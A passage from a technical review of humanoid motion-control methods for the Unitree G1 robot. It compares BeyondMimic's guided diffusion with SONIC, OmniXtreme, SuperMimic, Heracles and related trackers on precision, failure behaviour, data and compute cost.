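Guidance works better for a goal like "walk that way" than for one like "put your hand exactly here". The simplified calculation for joystick speeds helps to explain why. Suppose that, without a goal, the model would place the hand at heights that vary by 10 centimetres (one standard deviation), and the user wants it 20 centimetres above the average. With a weight of $w$ on the goal, the expected shortfall in centimetres is

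$$20\times\frac{100}{100+w}.$$

A guidance weight of 300 brings the hand to within 5 centimetres of its target, which is enough for a wave. Getting within 1 centimetre, as pressing a light switch might require, takes a weight of 1,900. This extra precision worsens balance, because stronger guidance overrides more of what the network has learned about moving without falling.

Even with a perfect prediction, the hand ends up in the predicted place only if the robot's commands have exactly the predicted effect. An error of 2 centimetres hardly matters for the pelvis during a walk, but it can make a hand miss the switch. Diffuse-CLoC's success with the ball shows that a hand can reach a target in simulation, where the state is known exactly. Reaching a ball also requires less precision than reaching a switch.

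### Repeating one pattern

The model can also get stuck repeating a movement. This probably has to do with how little of the past it receives. The August model received only four past steps, less than a tenth of a second at 50 steps per second, and had no clock or recording to show how far a movement had progressed.

In a hypothetical dance, the performer always hops four times and then turns. A model that receives only the last moment of a hop can't count the earlier hops. In the data, one hop in four leads to a turn, so the model would have a 25% chance of turning after any hop. It would hop four times on average, but about 6% of the time it would hop more than ten times. Small errors could make this worse if they move the robot away from the exact pose in which the performer began to turn.

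The August model had trouble switching between distant skills, which is a related problem. The walk into a flip-kick is good evidence that the latent version has overcome this problem for some pairs of skills.

It is less clear how general the improvement is, because all six reported acrobatic transitions begin or end with walking. Walking is easy to connect to other skills because performers walk before and after so many movements. Going directly from a roll into a spin-kick would be harder, and the model may need to walk in between, which would be fine for a demonstration but slow for a robot that has to react at once. The old problem is smaller but remains, since a model that repeats a pattern is also failing to leave its current movement.

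### Going still instead of thrashing

Liao and colleagues observed that the August model usually did very little in situations unlike its training data. If the robot fell, or if the gantry (the frame that holds it up during tests) blocked its way, it stayed largely still, and operators could then set it upright again. They contrast this with policies trained by reinforcement learning, which often make a robot move erratically in such situations and can make it dangerous to approach.

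A plausible explanation is that the combined model continues what it has just been doing. If the last few states show a motionless robot, the model would tend to keep it still. A tracking policy, by contrast, follows a recording that keeps running while the robot lies on the floor, so the targets for its limbs keep changing and the policy keeps moving the limbs toward them.

There is little evidence for this calm behaviour. Liao and colleagues report it as an observation, without giving the number of falls, the joint speeds or the torques, and without testing both kinds of policy in the same situations. They also mention that the combined model sometimes tried to recover. A simple test would be to lay the robot down in twenty different poses, run each controller for ten seconds and record the fastest movement of any limb.

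The observation may not hold for the later model either. Training on walking doesn't cover lying on the floor, but Unitree's recordings also include falling and getting up. If the later model was trained on those, a fallen G1 might start to get up while someone was bending over it. Even when the robot is still, its motors may be on, and it may start walking again once an operator lifts it back onto its feet.

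## Other ways to give one controller many skills

BeyondMimic trains a separate tracking policy for each recording, then merges the results into one model that users can steer. Since August 2025, other groups have tried different ways to put many skills into one controller for the same robot, the Unitree G1. Several started from BeyondMimic's tracking recipe.

### SONIC: one tracker for hundreds of hours of motion

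In *SONIC*, Luo, Yuan and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) trained a single policy on a whole motion library at once. They started with about 700 hours of motion capture and removed movements the robot can't do on a bare floor, such as climbing stairs or sitting down. This left 611 hours, about 250 times BeyondMimic's two and a half hours. Training took seven days on 128 GPUs, or roughly 21,000 GPU-hours.

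SONIC adapts BeyondMimic's training setup, including its scores for body position, orientation and velocity. Luo and colleagues added a reward for placing the head, hands and feet accurately. They also gave the policy ten past measurements and a view of the reference motion about a second ahead, neither of which BeyondMimic's trackers receive.

SONIC accepts a movement in three forms: robot joint angles, a human body pose, or head and hand positions combined with leg motion. A separate encoder network converts each form into a *token*, a list of 64 numbers, each rounded to one of 32 levels. For each movement, training penalises the squared difference between every pair of the three tokens.

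Since the tokens are nearly the same, one decoder can turn any of them into motor commands, and a user can switch from a gamepad to a virtual-reality headset without retraining. For text, music or video, another model first produces a human movement, which then goes through the human encoder.

On a real G1, SONIC completed 123 of 124 motion sequences, with one attempt at each. BeyondMimic's August hardware tests have no comparable count. SONIC's average error in body position was 25.7 millimetres, compared with 22.3 in simulation, but the feet were off by 53.7 millimetres, compared with 29.0. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the robot may lose its balance in very dynamic movements.

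They also compared SONIC with BeyondMimic in simulation, after retraining BeyondMimic as one tracker for many motions:

| Test motions | SONIC | BeyondMimic, retrained |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of movement | 98.5% | 82.0% |
| New performances of familiar movements | 99.2% | 85.4% |
| PHUMA, an outside dataset | 97.2% | 73.8% |

The retrained BeyondMimic was trained only on LAFAN1, while the first two test sets come from SONIC's own motion-capture collection. Luo and colleagues say the comparison mainly reflects scale and generalisation to other datasets. In a separate test, their smallest network, with 1.2 million parameters instead of 42 million, completed 98.0% of the new kinds of movement. Most of SONIC's lead therefore probably comes from its data rather than the size of its network.

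### OmniXtreme: why a larger library can make tracking worse

In *OmniXtreme*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that adding motions to a library can make a policy perform each one less well. Their team includes Unitree's chief executive, Wang Xingxing. They used BeyondMimic-style reinforcement learning to train single policies on growing sets of difficult motions, and tested each policy on the same ten motions. Accuracy fell steadily as the set grew, and beyond a certain size the policies failed much more often.

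One proposed cause is interference between motions that share a network. Suppose 90% of the practice is walking, which would improve if a number in the network rose by 0.1, and 10% is flips, which would improve if it fell by 0.5. The average update raises the number by 0.04, so walking improves slightly and flips get worse. The policy learns cautious movements that suit most of the library.

OmniXtreme avoids this in three steps:

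1. Reinforcement learning trains a specialist policy for each motion, as in BeyondMimic.
2. A general policy learns to reproduce the specialists' commands. During this training the general policy controls the simulated robot, and the specialist supplies the right command for every state the robot reaches. The training data therefore include the general policy's own mistakes.
3. A small extra policy learns to correct the general policy's commands in a simulation with more realistic motors.

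The technique in the second step is called DAgger, and a comparison table in *SuperMimic* also lists it for BeyondMimic's latent stage.

OmniXtreme's general policy uses *flow matching*, a close relative of diffusion. Training mixes a specialist's command $a^*$ with random noise $\epsilon$, and the network learns the direction from one to the other:

$$a_u=(1-u)\,a^*+u\,\epsilon,\qquad v(a_u,u)\approx\epsilon-a^*.$$

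To generate a command, the software starts from noise, at $u=1$, and moves against $v$ in small steps. If the noise is −1.5 and the right command is 0.5, then $v$ is −2, and five equal steps of +0.4 reach the command. Unlike BeyondMimic's diffusion model, this network generates only commands, so it predicts no body positions for a cost function to score.

The correction policy deals with limits that simpler simulations leave out. A motor produces less torque at high speed, so a simulator with a fixed torque limit may allow more torque than the real motor can deliver. In a hard landing, if a knee bends at 10 radians per second while its motor resists with 80 newton-metres, the motor has to absorb 800 watts, which can trigger the robot's electrical protection. OmniXtreme therefore penalises excessive braking power at the knees.

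Wang and colleagues compared training methods in simulation, using LAFAN1 and about 60 extreme moves:

| Training method | All motions | Extreme moves | Unseen motions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy, BeyondMimic-style reinforcement learning | 83.0% | 79.5% | 85.3% |
| Specialists merged into an ordinary network | 94.9% | 89.2% | 86.0% |
| Specialists merged by flow matching | 97.2% | 95.2% | 89.2% |
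| Flow matching plus correction policy | 98.5% | 95.6% | 89.5% |

Most of the improvement on the full library comes from training specialists first, which supports BeyondMimic's choice to do the same. Flow matching helps most with the extreme moves.

The correction policy added little in simulation but helped a lot on the real G1. Flips were unreliable without it, and other acrobatic moves failed consistently. With the policy, the robot succeeded in 143 of 157 attempts at 24 extreme moves, including 53 of 55 flips and 12 of 15 attempts in the "acrobatics" category. These counts are much stronger evidence of reliability than BeyondMimic's five repetitions in a row.

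### SuperMimic: learning from predicted physics

*SuperMimic* came from Berkeley in October 2026, with BeyondMimic's Qiayuan Liao as first author. It reuses BeyondMimic's tracking reward, with small changes to the penalties, but replaces the trial-and-error algorithm. While the policy practises in an ordinary simulator, a second network, the *world model*, learns to predict what the robot will do next:

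$$\hat s_{t+1}=f(\hat s_t,a_t,\xi).$$

Here $s$ is the robot's state, $a$ its command, and $\xi$ a list of properties such as floor friction. The policy then trains inside the world model for 32 steps, or 0.64 seconds, and a critic estimates the reward from later steps.

PPO, the algorithm that BeyondMimic and SONIC use, has to try varied commands and see which ones earn more. A world model also lets software calculate how a change in the policy's parameters $\theta$ would affect the reward. For a single step,

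$$\frac{\partial \hat r}{\partial\theta}=\frac{\partial \hat r}{\partial \hat s_{t+1}}\,\frac{\partial \hat s_{t+1}}{\partial a_t}\,\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial\theta}.$$

The software can calculate from one attempt that a stronger push at the knee would have raised the pelvis closer to its target. When this method and PPO were both trained inside a world model, this method matched PPO's best result with about 1/64 of the steps. The world model also runs more than ten times as fast as the simulator.

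The approach scales well because every motion involves the same body and the same physics. As the motion library grew from 1 to 264 hours, the world model's prediction error stayed roughly constant.

The cleanest comparison trains one policy on all 40 LAFAN1 recordings, with the same reward and policy size for both methods. *SuperMimic* reached 82% of the maximum reward in 1.2 hours on one graphics card. PPO with BeyondMimic's settings reached 60% after 18 hours on one card and 72% on eight. BeyondMimic itself uses separate policies, which have an easier task.

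The comparison with SONIC is larger but less even. After 3 hours on one card, *SuperMimic* had a higher score than SONIC's released policy, which had trained for 7 days on 128 cards:

| | SONIC | SuperMimic, 3 hours on 1 card | SuperMimic, 9.8 hours on 2 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures on 129,514 motions | 179 | 25 | 0 |
| Failures on 44 flips | 44 | 1 | 0 |
| Failures on 22 side rolls | 22 | 2 | 0 |

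SONIC used about 7,200 times as many GPU-hours as *SuperMimic*. However, *SuperMimic*'s H100 has up to 5.5 times the peak speed of SONIC's L40, and SONIC trained on 2.3 times as much motion. Dividing by both figures still leaves a factor of about 570, so these differences can't explain most of the gap.

The failure counts require more caution. Both policies had trained on the test motions, so *SuperMimic*'s zero failures show that it learned those motions but don't show whether it can follow new ones. The test also used *SuperMimic*'s failure rule, which includes body tilt, whereas SONIC's usual rule checks only heights. Some of the 179 failures might have counted as successes under SONIC's rule.

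SONIC's failures on flips and rolls fit OmniXtreme's account of interference, since a few dozen acrobatic clips among hundreds of thousands have little influence on training. But *SuperMimic* also trains one ordinary network on everything at once, without specialists, and that network performs the flips. The failures may therefore come more from how PPO trains a general policy than from limits on what one policy can represent. Testing *SuperMimic* on OmniXtreme's extreme moves would help check this. So far, *SuperMimic* has shown only four moves on a real G1, including a 360° flip, and reports no success rate for them.

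Training has become faster still. In *BlinkMimic*, Chen (2026) trained one policy for all 40 LAFAN1 recordings in an average of 3.4 minutes on a single RTX 4090, a card made for gaming PCs. Training counted as finished when the policy reached 82% of the maximum reward in simulation without failing on any recording. *XMimic and XSoma* (2026) cuts training time for motion tracking to under a minute.

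### Heracles: changing the command before the robot follows it

A tracker can make a fall worse because it keeps following the recording even when the robot is on the floor. *Heracles* (2026), from a team at X-Humanoid, puts a generative model between the requested movement and the tracker. The model takes the robot's current state and the requested pose and generates eight poses for the tracker to follow over the next 0.2 seconds. It replaces these poses with new ones 25 times a second.

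The generated poses almost match the requested movement when the robot is already close to it. If the robot is lying on the floor, they guide it through the early stages of getting up, and nobody has to write a rule for switching between the two cases.

BeyondMimic also generates movement from the robot's current state, but its user sets the goal with a cost function. Heracles receives its goal as an ordinary input during training, so it needs no gradient or guidance weight when it runs, and five steps are enough. However, its users can only set goals that they can express as a pose or a reference motion.

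The two systems also produce commands differently. BeyondMimic's model, trained on a simulated robot, generates movement and commands together. Heracles learns from motion recordings and generates only movement, relying on its tracker to make that movement physically possible.

The team tested Heracles in simulation on 101 unseen sequences. The score is the share of time in which the pelvis stayed within 30 centimetres of the right height and about 69° of the right orientation:

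| Controller | All sequences | Falling and getting up |
|---|---|---|
| Heracles | 90.6% | 90.0% |
| Heracles's tracker alone | 87.2% | 48.2% |
| Plain network with BeyondMimic-style inputs | 84.8% | 44.0% |
| SONIC | 79.3% | 42.8% |

The generative model adds 3 percentage points overall but 42 when the robot has to fall or get up. It also makes the robot follow the requested joint angles less closely than its own tracker or the plain network does, which is expected because the system may replace the request. SONIC's low score probably doesn't represent NVIDIA's full model, because the Heracles team reproduced SONIC from its released code and gave all methods the same training budget. On a real G1, Heracles walked, ran and performed a 360° kick, but the team gives no success rate.

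### Data and computing cost

| System | Motion data | Training cost | Tests on a real G1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeyondMimic | About 2.5 hours | About 310 GPU-hours for 25 long recordings, plus distillation (estimate) | 29 clips in August 2025; no success rate |
| SONIC | 611 hours | About 21,000 GPU-hours | 123 of 124 sequences |
| OmniXtreme | LAFAN1 and about 60 extreme moves | Not given | 143 of 157 attempts at extreme moves |
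| SuperMimic | 264 hours | 3 to 20 GPU-hours | 4 moves; no success rate |
| Heracles | Several public collections and private recordings | Not given | Walking, running and kicks; no success rate |

The BeyondMimic estimate assumes half a day on one graphics card for each long recording, based on Amadio and Mingo Hoffman's training speed. Those 25 recordings contain about 75 minutes of motion, so training takes around 250 GPU-hours per hour of motion. SONIC takes about 35 GPU-hours per hour of motion, and *SuperMimic*'s three-hour run works out to about 40 GPU-seconds. The cards differ, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that training separate policies scales badly. At BeyondMimic's rate, SONIC's library would take about 150,000 GPU-hours.

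Training separate policies is practical for a few hours of motion, but BeyondMimic's second stage only needs good examples of commands, which could also come from a general tracker such as *SuperMimic*. The diffusion model would still provide steering, and there would be no need to train many specialist policies.

### Giving the robot a new task

SONIC can also do some new tasks without retraining. Its planner generates a movement that connects the robot's current pose to a target pose 0.8 to 2.4 seconds ahead. The user sets the speed, direction and style, such as a stealthy walk. The planner runs on the robot's own computer and makes a new plan up to ten times a second.

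In August 2025, Liao and colleagues considered it untested in the real world to replan this often with a separate tracker. SONIC shows that this can work on a G1. Luo and colleagues reduced the mismatch between planner and tracker by training both on the same motion data and by disturbing the tracker's targets during training. They also smoothed out impossible requests, such as an instant change from running forward to running backward. A cost function remains more flexible because it can score any part of the predicted movement.

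*SuperMimic* can learn a new kind of command by training a small extra encoder with a reward for the task. For velocity commands, the typical error was 16%, compared with 49% for an encoder that learned only by imitating recordings. These figures don't show whether it steers better than BeyondMimic, because the 49% baseline doesn't use BeyondMimic's guidance and BeyondMimic's 12% walking error comes from a different test. A cost function like BeyondMimic's suits a one-off task, but the extra training makes sense for a command that people use every day.

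A task can also restrict how the robot moves. *RedirectMimic* (Wang and Shi, 2026) built a tracker for 7,509 clips with BeyondMimic's reward, then retrained it for 15,000 updates to keep the robot's arms down when a recording contained an overhead reach. In simulation, the retraining cut overhead reaches from 74% of test runs to 3%, but falls rose from 1.4% to 2.2%. A BeyondMimic user could instead spend a few minutes adding a penalty for hand height, but would have to tune its weight.

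### Handling objects and seeing the surroundings

Like BeyondMimic's tracking policies, these trackers use no camera images, so they can't detect a step or a missing box in advance. Cleaning the data also removes much of the practice with stairs and objects. *SuperMimic* trains only on flat ground and discarded 12,706 of 142,220 clips, most of them because their names mentioned things such as stairs, chairs or boxes.

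SONIC comes closest to useful work with objects, by adding a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and instructions into robot actions. This model produces SONIC's movement tokens, and the tracker carries them out. People first had to demonstrate each task by controlling the robot remotely:

| Task | Demonstrations | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Put an apple on a plate | 300 | 18 of 20 |
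| Step on a pedal to open a bin | 200 | 7 of 10 |
| Pick up a can, open the bin and throw the can in | 1,000 | 6 of 10 |

Tokens made the tasks much easier to learn. When the model had to produce full body poses instead, it never completed the task with the can.

In this system, the added model has to detect that a can has slipped, because the tracker has no information about the can. Heracles is also shown handling an object, but its only inputs are the robot's state and the requested movement. BeyondMimic would need more than a camera to handle objects, because its model doesn't predict how they move.
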